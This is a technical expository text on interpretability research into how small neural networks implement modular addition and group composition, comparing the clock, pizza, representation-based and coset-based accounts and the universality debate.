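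The trained networks use many more directions. In a related network with no attention and two layers of neurons, Zhong and colleagues read the weights directly and found 44 first-layer neurons that served a single circle. They fed points at angle $t$ on a unit circle into the weighted sum of these neurons, and the result was very close to $8\cos(2t+2)$. (The second layer's ReLU turned out to do nothing useful. Without it, the network still got every pair right.)

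That shows that the neurons double the angle, but it's a check of the output and not much of an explanation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, supplied one. They trained transformers with constant attention modulo 59 and looked at the direction $\phi$, or phase, in which each neuron measures the average. The neuron's preactivation is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}-\phi\Big).$$

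They found that the neuron's effect on the logit of answer $c$ follows $\cos(wc - 2\phi)$. In other words, the output phase is twice the input phase, and this relation held with an $R^2$ above 0.99 at one frequency of their main network. ($R^2$ is another name for the fraction of variance explained.) If the phases are spread evenly round the circle, then adding up the neurons approximates an integral over $\phi$:

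$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\cos\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}-\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc-2\phi)\,d\phi=\frac23\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is the pizza's logit, up to the constant 2/3. It works because the ReLU is the sum of two terms, $x/2$ and $|x|/2$. As $\phi$ goes once round the circle, the $x/2$ term completes one cycle while the output weight completes two, so their product sums to zero. The $|x|/2$ term repeats every half-turn, so it contains a wave that also completes two cycles. That wave remains in the sum, and its phase is the doubled angle.

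Yip and colleagues therefore describe the layer as a numerical integrator. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under a curve; its phase sets the rectangle's position and its weights set the width. In their main network, the sum over neurons differed from the true integral by 3 to 5 per cent.

They also derived a guaranteed bound on the error from the weights alone, without running every input. The bound was 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's typical size, at least ten times the real error. Anything under 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something real about the weights. But errors of half the signal would ruin the network's answers, so the bound is far too loose to prove that the network is accurate.

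They repeated the analysis on 150 more seeds, with less tidy results. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. The researchers checked the integration error only in those 100, where it was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies. Their conclusion that numerical integration appears in most trained networks is fair, but they didn't test a third of the networks for it. Only 54 of the 100 networks passed a fairly lenient check for evenly spread phases.

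*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also supports the absolute-value reading. It reports that phases are consistently uniform in wide networks, and that a network trained with ReLU stays perfectly accurate when the researchers replace ReLU with various other nonlinearities at test time. The replacements need an even component, a part that gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output, as $|x|$ and $x^2$ do.

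### Telling the two algorithms apart

To sort hundreds of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the two inputs have the same effect. For a triple $(a, b, c)$, it is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for $c$ with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, averaged over 100 random triples. A pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the two gradients match. In a clock, the effect of moving $a$'s point depends on where $b$'s point is, and vice versa, so the gradients generally differ.

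*Distance irrelevance* measures whether the network's confidence depends on $a-b$. Let $L_{i,j}$ be the logit that the network gives to the right answer for inputs $i$ and $j$. Then

$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_i\,(L_{i,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}.$$

The numerator is the average spread among pairs with the same difference, and the denominator is the spread among all pairs. The ratio is near 0 when the difference between the inputs accounts for nearly all the variation in the right answer's logit, and near 1 when it accounts for almost none.

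| Measurement | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Distance irrelevance is a better test of Model A than gradient symmetricity. Model A's gradient symmetricity would be close to 100 per cent whatever it had learned, because constant attention adds the two embeddings before any neuron receives them. The value falls slightly short of 100 per cent because $b$'s embedding also reaches the neurons by a direct route around the attention. Gradient symmetricity is therefore informative only for networks whose attention can vary. Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as the deciding measure for pizzas and use gradient symmetricity mainly to rule out clocks.

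They also cut each network's embeddings down to one circle at a time. In this test, the pizza formula fit Model A's logits better than the clock formula did (99 per cent against 75), and this held for each of the three main circles. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8 per cent of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on $a-b$. This is the most convincing evidence in the paper, because the pizza algorithm predicts which pairs should fail as well as how many.

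With one circle left, Model B's correct logits did vary with $a+b$, which the clock doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues guess that the network computes the combined angle almost without noise but that the final scoring is imperfect when the other circles are missing.

The jump from 32.8 to 91.4 per cent comes from the extra circles. Model A runs several flawed pizzas in parallel, at different frequencies, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. Adding the logits therefore lets the circles that work for a pair outweigh the one that fails.

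### Partner circles, and a pizza that looks like a clock

Each of Model A's three main circles also had a partner, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. The partner places the inputs at twice the main circle's frequency, so inputs opposite each other on the main circle land in the same place. On a clock face, this doubling moves 1 and 7 to 60 degrees, and 2 and 8 to 120.

The partner then scores each answer by how far it points *away* from the average, using the main circle's positions for the answers. For 1 + 7, the answer opposite 60 degrees is at 240 degrees, which is 8. For 2 + 8, the answer opposite 120 degrees is at 300, which is 10. Both are correct, and this step doesn't even need a ReLU, because the embedding has already doubled the angle. In general, the partner contributes

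$$-\cos(w(a-b))\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This formula explained about 97 per cent of the variance in the logits when the researchers kept only a partner circle. The partner favours the wrong answers when $a$ and $b$ are close together, but the main pizza is strongest there and outweighs it.

By the end of training, Model A barely depended on its partners and still got 99.7 per cent of pairs right without them. The paper doesn't reconcile this with the 91.4 per cent for three circles. In a similar network after only 600 passes through the data, removing the visible partner lowered accuracy more, from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that partners form early to handle the opposite pairs and that weight decay later prunes them.

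In the networks that Yip and colleagues trained, the partners still changed the logits a great deal at the end. The clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the main network's logits and the pizza formula only 86 per cent, even though the network had constant attention. When the researchers counted only the $|x|/2$ half of each ReLU, the clock formula explained 85 per cent and the pizza formula 99 per cent. The neurons were running the pizza algorithm, and the $x/2$ half, which adds up to zero in the integral above, carried a correction. Most neurons also responded weakly to a wave at twice their main frequency, and that wave's contribution has the same form as a partner circle's.

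A short calculation shows how effective this can be. Adding a partner of strength $\beta$ changes the factor in front of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ to

$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|-\beta\cos(w(a-b)).$$

At $\beta = 0.42$, the second term cancels most of the variation in the first. The factor is then nearly constant, so a plain clock formula would explain about 99 per cent of the variance. A pizza with well-tuned partners therefore has almost the same logits as a clock.

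Weight decay could explain the difference between the two sets of networks, though neither paper tests this. Zhong and colleagues set it to 2, and Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01, which would prune far less.

The result weakens some of the evidence for the clock. A plain cosine fits the logits of Nanda and colleagues' main network too well for the network to be a bare pizza, but a pizza with partners could produce the same fit. Distance irrelevance is also computed only from the logits, so a network with pizza neurons could still score like a clock.

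### What decides which algorithm a network learns

To find out what tips a network one way or the other, Zhong and colleagues built a dial between Models A and B. They replaced each attention matrix $M$ with $\alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones. The number $\alpha$ is the attention rate. At 0 attention is constant, and at 1 it is ordinary. (The description of this work by Yip and colleagues has the scale the wrong way round.)

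They then trained many one-layer transformers of width 128 at random attention rates. Pizzas dominated at low rates and clocks at high rates, with a clear transition between them. In further runs they also varied the width from 32 to 512. In wider networks, clocks became dominant only at a higher attention rate, and the boundary between the two algorithms was close to a straight line. They attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more powerful, while each attention weight remains a single number at any width.

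If the trend continues, a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. The paper reports one such network, of width 1,024, trained after several attempts. Its distance irrelevance of 0.156 and gradient symmetricity of 0.995 are both typical of a pizza. The high symmetricity is informative here because the attention wasn't forced to be constant. However, this is only one network, and the paper doesn't report the results of the other attempts.

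The changeover still occurred when a smoother nonlinearity (GeLU) replaced ReLU, when $a$ and $b$ had separate embeddings, or when the input included an equals sign. In a network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

The paper's introduction calls these transitions sharp, but a later section describes the change as continuous and suggests that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. Such hybrids seem plausible because the circles operate more or less independently. They would also mean that some networks don't learn a single algorithm.

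A bigger limitation of the main diagrams is that they leave out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues plotted only networks with circular embeddings, which made up only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 10, 12 and 6 per cent of those with two, three and four layers. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional looping curves. The researchers call these solutions non-circular and leave them for later study.

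It isn't clear how many of these networks use a different algorithm. The test for circularity takes the four directions in which the embeddings vary most (the first four principal components) and measures how well each matches a single wave. To pass, a network has to average at least 99.5 per cent. But when two circles are about the same size, principal component analysis doesn't necessarily separate them, and one component can mix two frequencies. Such a network would fail the test even though it adds on circles in the usual way. The looping curves resemble Lissajous figures, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other, so at least some of them may be circles that the analysis has mixed together.

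### Where the multiplication happens

The clock needs products of $a$'s waves and $b$'s waves, and the papers differ on where the network computes them. Nanda and colleagues say that attention and the ReLU neurons compute them together. Zhong and colleagues separate the two roles more clearly. In their account, a clock uses attention to multiply, while a pizza needs only an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

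The original clock network doesn't fit this division very well. At the three key frequencies where its attention formed no products (14, 41 and 42), its neurons received little more than the sum of the two embeddings, as Model A's neurons do. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric combination of the sines and cosines of two angles contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. So at these frequencies, the original clock network's neurons seem to start from the same inputs as a pizza network's.

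They don't produce a bare pizza's outputs, though, because plain waves in $a+b$ fit the quantities that the output weights read at these frequencies too well. Something offsets the dependence on $a-b$. Partner circles are the obvious candidate, but they would need the frequencies 28, 31 and 29, and the embedding has only one appreciable frequency besides the five key ones. Unless very faint waves are enough, partner circles can explain at most one of the three.

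ReLU neurons can also produce clock-like logits without attention to do the multiplication. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues compare simple networks that add the two embeddings with one that concatenates them, so that each neuron can weight $a$ and $b$ separately. The concatenating network had very high distance irrelevance, as a clock does. After circle isolation, its logits looked similar but not identical to a clock's. Using separate embeddings for $a$ and $b$ but still adding them made little difference.

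The trigonometry suggests why. A neuron with separate phases for its two inputs computes

$$\cos(wa-\phi)+\cos(wb-\psi)=2\cos\frac{w(a-b)-(\phi-\psi)}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a+b)-(\phi+\psi)}{2}.$$

This neuron is weak at a value of $a-b$ that depends on $\phi - \psi$. If $\phi - \psi$ varies from neuron to neuron, the neurons are weak at different values of $a-b$, and their total need not depend on $a-b$ at all. Doubling the angle as before then gives a plain $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, later found that $\phi - \psi$ does vary between neurons in concatenating networks.

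### The 2023 conclusion about universality

Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks don't reliably rediscover known algorithms. Small changes in settings or starting weights can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different algorithm from the same training data, and some networks run several imperfect copies at once. They argued that researchers should map which algorithms arise under which conditions instead of expecting a single one.

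How much this counts against universality depends on the version of the claim. Strong universality concerns networks trained in a similar way, and constant attention is a substantial change because it removes one way for the network to multiply. The comparison between Models A and B is therefore weaker evidence against strong universality than it first appears. The pizza found at width 1,024 is more relevant because that network had ordinary attention, but changing the width also changes the set-up. Weak universality can still hold if clock and pizza count as members of one family. Both put numbers on circles, use a few frequencies, and add up cosines that peak at the right answer, but they combine the two points differently.

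Even that difference is now disputed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the pizza's dependence on $a-b$ in one of the original clock networks, and they argue that clock and pizza are the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common pattern in Model A and a clock network.

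## Composition through group representations, and the first universality claim

The clock and pizza algorithms both represent numbers as points on circles, which only works when a group's irreps are rotations. Permutations of five objects can't be represented this way. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm, group composition via representations (GCR), that does for any finite group what the clock does for modular addition. They studied one network in detail, then tested 56 networks on seven groups, and used the results to assess the universality hypothesis.

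### The algorithm

GCR uses an irrep $\rho$ with matrices of size $d \times d$, and it has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \chi(abc^{-1})$, where $\chi$ is the character of $\rho$.

As in Fourier multiplication, the hard step is computing the matrix product. Scoring is easy because the trace only multiplies each entry of $\rho(ab)$ by a fixed entry of $\rho(c^{-1})$ and adds up the results. A network without attention has to compute this product with its ReLU neurons.

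The correct answer, $c = ab$, gets the highest score because it makes $abc^{-1}$ the identity, and the trace of $\rho(g)$ is largest when $g$ is the identity. In a group of $n$ elements, $g^n$ is the identity, so $\rho(g)^n = I$ and every eigenvalue of $\rho(g)$ is a complex number of absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of the $d$ eigenvalues, so it is at most $d$, and it equals $d$ only if they are all 1, which makes $\rho(g)$ the identity matrix. If $\rho$ is faithful, this happens only when $g$ is the identity, so every other answer scores lower.

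$S_3$ is small enough to work through. Let $a$ be ACB, which swaps the last two places, and let $b$ be CAB, which moves everything one place to the right. Doing $b$ and then $a$ takes ABC to CAB and then to CBA. In the two-dimensional irrep, the same calculation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

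and the result is the matrix of CBA. The six possible answers then get these scores:

| Answer $c$ | What $abc^{-1}$ is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CBA (right) | the identity | 2 |
| ABC, BCA, CAB | a swap | 0 |
| BAC, ACB | a turn | −1 |

For a cyclic group, the matrices are rotations and GCR is Fourier multiplication. The matrix product gives the angle-addition identities, and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The trigonometry in the modular addition network therefore looks like one case of a method for groups in general.

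### The main $S_5$ network

Chughtai and colleagues trained their main network, which had no attention, on 40 per cent of the pairs of elements of $S_5$, for 250,000 passes through the data. $S_5$ has six nontrivial irreps: the sign, the 4 × 4 standard irrep, the standard irrep multiplied by the sign, two 5 × 5 irreps and one 6 × 6 irrep. The standard irrep comes from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices, just as the 2 × 2 irrep of $S_3$ comes from the 3 × 3 ones.

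The researchers first compared the logits with the characters. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard character, 0.509 for the sign and zero for the other four. Characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations add, and the two characters together explain 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The network learned the sign around pass 250 and the standard irrep around pass 50,000.

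The sign can't solve the task alone, since 60 of the 120 permutations share the right parity, but it helps. The standard character equals the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. With the standard irrep alone, the right answer therefore scores 4 and any answer one swap away scores 2. A swap changes the parity, so the sign lowers the scores of those answers. Once the sign has at least half the weight of the standard character, the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer grows from 2 to 3. In the main network, the sign has about two thirds of the standard character's weight.

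The weights contain the same two irreps. The standard irrep makes up 93.0 per cent of each input embedding and the sign irrep 6.95 per cent, with almost nothing left over. In a random embedding, the figures would be about 13 and 1 per cent. The output weights are 84.5 per cent standard and 9.58 per cent sign, with a larger remainder of 5.96 per cent.

The neurons split up by irrep too, with 119 used for the standard irrep, 7 for the sign irrep, and 2 that never activate. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, where that differs). The proof covers networks that square their preactivations and are trained on every pair of group elements, under an idealised form of gradient descent.

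Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons' outputs. A change of coordinates gave the sign exactly and the standard matrices with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$. But they had first projected the outputs onto the space that the matrix entries span, so the tiny error mainly confirms that all sixteen entries can be read out separately.

The ablations are stronger evidence. Guessing evenly among the 120 answers would give a loss of 4.79.

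| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neurons' outputs with exact entries of $\rho(ab)$ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the sign's $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Delete the standard irrep's $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Delete the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Delete the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| Keep only the 5.96 per cent remainder of the output weights | 4.80 |

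The network does worse than chance without the standard irrep, but it still does well without the sign irrep. Its confidence drops in the second case, as one would expect if the sign irrep only increases the correct answer's lead over the others.

### The product term

GCR needs $\rho(ab)$ in the neurons, but $\rho(ab)$ accounts for only a small part of what they output:

| Neurons | $\rho(a)$ | $\rho(b)$ | $\rho(ab)$ | Remainder |
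|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

Chughtai and colleagues argue that the 11.3 per cent is still the part that matters, because deleting everything else from the neurons did not change the loss, whereas deleting this part raised the loss to 7.55.

A low share is also what one should expect from a ReLU, because its output includes half of its input, which is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$. Those terms take up much of the variance but can't pick out the right answer. The sign neurons show this exactly. If $s$ and $t$ are the signs of $a$ and $b$, each 1 or −1, then

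$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)=\tfrac12\,(1+s+t+st),$$

which has equal shares for $s$, $t$ and the product $st$.

For the sign, the paper shows in full how neurons multiply:

$$2st=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s).$$

The researchers found neurons of all four kinds in the network, and its output weights supply the minus signs. (The paper's own equation adds all four terms, which would always give 2.)

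There is no such derivation for the standard irrep, which contributes most to the network's output. The paper offers a recipe for multiplying two entries that are each 0, 1 or −1 using four neurons, but it needs a constant inside each neuron, and this network has no bias terms. The embeddings can't supply a constant either, because they contain almost nothing outside the two key irreps. The network also has too few neurons. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices entry by entry takes 64 products, or 256 neurons at four each, and the network has 119. Chughtai and colleagues don't expect it to work entry by entry and suggest an efficient method such as Strassen's, but the 49 products that method needs would still take 196 neurons by this recipe.

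The ablations can't show whether the network multiplies matrices. The entries of $\rho(ab)$ span a space of functions of the product $ab$, and any circuit whose useful output lies in that space would pass the same tests, whether or not it multiplied matrices. So the evidence establishes what information the neurons pass on, but matrix multiplication is still a hypothesis about how they compute it.

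### Seven groups and two architectures

For the universality test, Chughtai and colleagues added a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues used. They trained four networks of each type on seven groups. $C_{113}$ and $C_{118}$ are cyclic. $D_{59}$ and $D_{61}$ are dihedral groups, which contain the rotations and reflections of a polygon with 59 or 61 sides. The others are $S_5$, $S_6$ and $A_5$, the group of even permutations of five objects. An irrep counted as "key" for a network if its character's correlation with the logits was above 0.005.

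| Group | Elements | Key irreps, no attention | Key irreps, transformer | Logit variance explained, no attention | Logit variance explained, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_{113}$ | 113 | 10–15 | 3–4 | 93–98% | 95–98% |
| $C_{118}$ | 118 | 11–12 | 3–5 | 97–98% | 97–99% |
| $D_{59}$ | 118 | 9–12 | 3–5 | 49–57% | 46–68% |
| $D_{61}$ | 122 | 11–15 | 3–9 | 50–55% | 41–59% |
| $S_5$ | 120 | 2–4 | 2 | 39–85% | 59–73% |
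| $S_6$ | 720 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 35–64% | 45–66% |
| $A_5$ | 60 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 44–51% | 25–63% |

The paper concludes that all of these networks implement GCR. For every group and architecture, the key irreps explain on average at least 94 per cent of the embeddings, and deleting the $\rho(ab)$ terms always raises the loss above chance. Some networks use only one irrep. An $S_6$ transformer with a single 5 × 5 irrep reached a loss of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which fits the proof that one faithful irrep is enough.

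The logits fit much less well than those of the main network. Of the 40 networks trained on non-cyclic groups, one reaches 84.8 per cent and appears to be the main network, while the other 39 range from 25 to 73 per cent. These figures are missing from the paper's main table of results, but an appendix lists and discusses them. The researchers' explanation is that ReLUs only approximate the matrix product, so unwanted terms enter the logits. They suspect that cyclic groups avoid this because of special properties of the Fourier transform.

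Leakage is a reasonable explanation for the networks without attention. In all 20 of those trained on non-cyclic groups, keeping only the $\rho(ab)$ terms lowered the loss, so the unexplained part of the logits wasn't helping. Oddly, the same test raised the loss in 14 of the 16 cyclic networks, where the logits fit best. The loss usually stayed below 0.04, but in one $C_{118}$ transformer it rose from about $10^{-7}$ to 1.01, so that network must have relied on something outside its key irreps.

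Any function on a group is a sum of irreps, so finding irreps in a network's weights is informative only if there are few of them. In the main network, the key irreps cover 17 of the 120 available dimensions, so the result is informative. One of the $A_5$ networks, however, used all four of that group's nontrivial irreps, which together cover everything except the constant, so the 99 per cent fit of its embeddings means very little.

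### Which irreps the networks learned

The researchers also trained 50 networks without attention on $S_5$, differing only in the random seed. The networks most often had two key irreps, typically the sign and standard irreps, but some had more. The second 4 × 4 irrep and the two 5 × 5 irreps appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and no network learned the 6 × 6 irrep. The choice of irreps varied even when the training data were identical.

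Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer simple irreps, meaning small ones. The smallest faithful irreps of $S_5$ are 4 × 4, so larger ones should have been unnecessary, yet networks often learned 5 × 5 irreps. One transformer trained on $A_5$ used only a 4 × 4 irrep, although $A_5$ has two faithful 3 × 3 ones.

The preference for the standard irrep over the other 4 × 4 one was also surprising, because the other one performs better for the same total weight. This is expected because its characters are the standard irrep's multiplied by the sign. An answer one swap away from the right one therefore scores −2 instead of 2, and the right answer scores 3 more than the next best. The sign irrep may remove this advantage, because the 50 networks consistently learned it first, and a network that already has it can get the same margin of 3 from the standard irrep.

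Still, the paper does report a trend towards smaller irreps, though not a strict rule. $S_6$ has irreps of sizes 1, 5, 9, 10 and 16, and all eight $S_6$ networks used only sizes 1 and 5.

The order of learning varied too. Networks usually learned smaller irreps first, but one $A_5$ network without attention learned the 5 × 5 irrep first and the smaller ones later. Of the four $C_{118}$ networks without attention, one learned the sign irrep first, two learned it seventh and one never learned it. In one $S_5$ run, the test loss fell, levelled off while the network learned a 5 × 5 irrep, and then fell again. For networks with polynomial activations, *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives an order from how strongly the input encoding contains each irrep. One-hot inputs contain irreps of the same size equally, so this would not determine which of, for example, the two 4 × 4 irreps is learned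 first.

Transformers learned fewer irreps than the other networks, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues treat this as evidence against the strongest forms of universality. For cyclic groups, their counting method may explain part of the difference. The twelve key frequencies of one $C_{118}$ network are 1, 12, 22, 31, 45 and 49, plus the doubles of those six (doubling 31 gives 62, which is the same wave as 56). Most of the other cyclic networks without attention also contain many doubles, but the cyclic transformers contain none. A ReLU turns one wave into a mixture that includes weaker waves at multiples of its frequency, so the doubles could be by-products of the main frequencies rather than frequencies learned separately. Leaving them out would roughly halve the counts and narrow the gap.

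A later experiment found less variety among the smallest faithful irreps of $S_5$. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained 20 networks without attention, and the same 4 × 4 irrep ended up stronger than the other in all 20. In eight of the networks, though, it held only 33 to 58 per cent of the embedding at the end, with the rest in other irreps. Changing the initial embedding could reverse this result. A random embedding has about 13 per cent of its strength in each 4 × 4 irrep, and when Jeong and colleagues raised the usually weaker one's initial share to 18 per cent, it ended up stronger in all ten runs.

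### Two claims in one verdict

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak universality and count against strong universality. They found the same family of circuits, one for each irrep, in all the networks they studied, but the choice of circuits, their number, and the order in which a network learned them were somewhat arbitrary.

This verdict combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that the choice of irreps varies, which we can check from the logits and embeddings without knowing how the neurons compute anything. The 50 seeds support this claim well, even though some irreps clearly appear more often than others. It is enough to reject strong universality as the paper defines it, where "the same features" means the same irreps.

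The claim that all the networks run GCR requires their neurons to compute the matrix product, and the paper demonstrates this only for the sign representation. Stander and colleagues repeated the $S_5$ experiment and also found weights concentrated on a few irreps. However, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the sign, and they proposed a different algorithm. If they are right, weak universality could still hold, with a different family of circuits in place of GCR.

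The paper also revives the idea of a periodic table of features. The researchers found only two of the six possible $S_5$ circuits in their main network, and found others only by looking at more networks. They therefore recommend checking any explanation on many networks, which they hope could produce a table of the features that networks use for real tasks. Even with 50 seeds, the table for $S_5$ was incomplete, because no network learned the 6 × 6 irrep. The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment only weakly supports the larger hope, because representation theory had already listed the table's entries, so Chughtai and colleagues didn't have to discover them by studying networks.

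## Coset circuits: the same networks read differently

GCR doesn't explain how 119 ReLU neurons could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. Stander and colleagues looked for this multiplication in networks trained on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and didn't find it. They copied the set-up of Chughtai and colleagues, using the released code and discussions with Chughtai, and reproduced almost all of the earlier measurements, but they explain them differently. In their account, each neuron tests whether the product lies in one particular coset, and the network picks the only permutation that fits all the tests.

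They began with the same observation as GCR, that each neuron concentrates on a single irrep. This didn't suggest a mechanism on its own. After many failed attempts to find one, they noticed a neuron that had nearly the same value for all permutations in the same coset of $F_{20}$, a subgroup of $S_5$ with 20 elements. GCR gives no reason to expect this, so they looked for the same pattern in the other neurons.

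### The sign neuron

The simplest coset test is for parity. Let $s$ and $t$ be the signs of $a$ and $b$, each 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. One of the neurons in the paper computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x(t-s))$, where $x$ is a positive constant:

| $a$ | $b$ | Product $ab$ | Preactivation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | even | 0 | 0 |
| odd | odd | even | 0 | 0 |
| odd | even | odd | $2x$ | $2x$ |
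| even | odd | odd | $-2x$ | 0 |

If this neuron fires, the product is certainly odd. If it stays silent, the product is probably even, but the neuron also misses half of the odd products, because ReLU turns $-2x$ into 0. A second neuron with the opposite weights catches those. Together the two neurons give

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x(t-s))+\mathrm{ReLU}(x(s-t))=x\,|t-s|=x\,(1-st).$$

The right-hand side contains the product of the two signs, so for parity, testing for a coset and multiplying representations are the same computation. The two accounts differ only on the larger irreps.

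### Neurons for other cosets

The cosets of $a$ and $b$ determine the coset of $ab$ when the subgroup is the even permutations, but usually don't for a subgroup such as $S_4$. The networks solve this problem by using different conjugates of the subgroup for the two inputs.

When $a$ and $b$ are shuffles of five objects in five places, the product $ab$ applies $b$ first and then $a$. The shuffle $b$ moves the object in first place to some place $m$, and $a$ moves the object in some place $n$ to fifth place. So $ab$ moves the object in first place to fifth place exactly when $m = n$.

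Let $H_1$ be the 24 permutations that fix the first place and $H_5$ the 24 that fix the fifth. Knowing $m$ is the same as knowing which left coset of $H_1$ contains $b$, and knowing $n$ is the same as knowing which right coset of $H_5$ contains $a$. The 24 products for which $m = n$ form a left coset of $H_1$ that is also a right coset of $H_5$. If $m$ and $n$ differ, the product could be any of the other 96 permutations.

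A neuron can check whether $m = n$ by giving each place a number. Suppose the numbers for places 1 to 5 are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The weights for the left input add the number of place $n$, and the weights for the right input subtract the number of place $m$:

| Place $n$ (from $a$) | Place $m$ (from $b$) | Preactivation | Output | In the shared coset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | yes |
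| 1 | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | no |
| 4 | 1 | −2 − 4 = −6 | 0 | no |

If the five numbers are all different, the two values cancel only when the places match. Of the 25 combinations of $n$ and $m$, 5 give zero, 10 give a positive number and 10 give a negative one. The neuron therefore fires for 40 per cent of input pairs, and the product is never in the coset when it fires. When it does not fire, the chance that the product is in the coset rises only from one in five to one in three.

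Using several neurons for each coset reduces this uncertainty. Stander and colleagues found between one and fifteen, typically about four. A product outside the coset may leave one of them silent, but probably not all. When any of them fires, the output weights lower the logits of the permutations in that coset and raise the others. The right answer avoids these penalties because a coset's neurons stay silent when the product is in it.

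There are 25 such cosets, one for each way of matching a starting place with a final place. Together they identify any permutation. For example, if a permutation reverses five objects, the five tests for which object ends up in first place rule out every object except the last one. The tests for the other places work the same way, and together they give the whole arrangement.

Stander and colleagues state that the shared cosets of any subgroup's conjugates identify every element of the group. This claim is slightly too general, because it holds only if the identity is the only element that all the conjugates contain. In $S_5$, the subgroup of even permutations has no other conjugates, so parity tests alone leave 60 possible answers. Every smaller subgroup meets the condition.

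### Which irreps have a matching subgroup

A neuron that tracks cosets can look like one that tracks an irrep, but the match is exact only for some subgroups. Stander and colleagues took the indicator function of each type of subgroup in $S_5$ (1 on the subgroup, 0 elsewhere), removed its average, and measured how much of the rest belongs to each irrep. Only three types have everything in one irrep:

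| Subgroup | Elements | Cosets | Irrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even permutations, $A_5$ | 60 | 2 | Sign |
| $S_4$ | 24 | 5 | Standard, 4 × 4 |
| $F_{20}$ | 20 | 6 | One of the two 5 × 5 irreps |

The 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained also used the other 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 irreps, which don't have their own subgroups in this table. The paper's worked examples don't cover these cases, but a similar neuron is possible for the second 4 × 4 irrep if the number for each place is multiplied by the sign of the permutation. Provided that no two places have the same number up to sign, the left and right values then cancel only if the product makes the required move and is even. This neuron has ten possible values for each input and tests for a coset of $A_4$, which has 12 elements. So cosets can still describe such networks, but the description is less simple than one subgroup type for each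 irrep.

### Measuring how closely neurons follow cosets

To check every neuron, Stander and colleagues defined the concentration of a function $f$ on the cosets of a subgroup $H$:

$$C_H(f)=\frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}\big[f|_{gH}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}.$$

The numerator adds up the variance inside each coset, and the denominator is the variance over the whole group. For each neuron, they searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ for the one with the lowest ratio. They treat a ratio below 1 as a sign that the cosets help explain the neuron.

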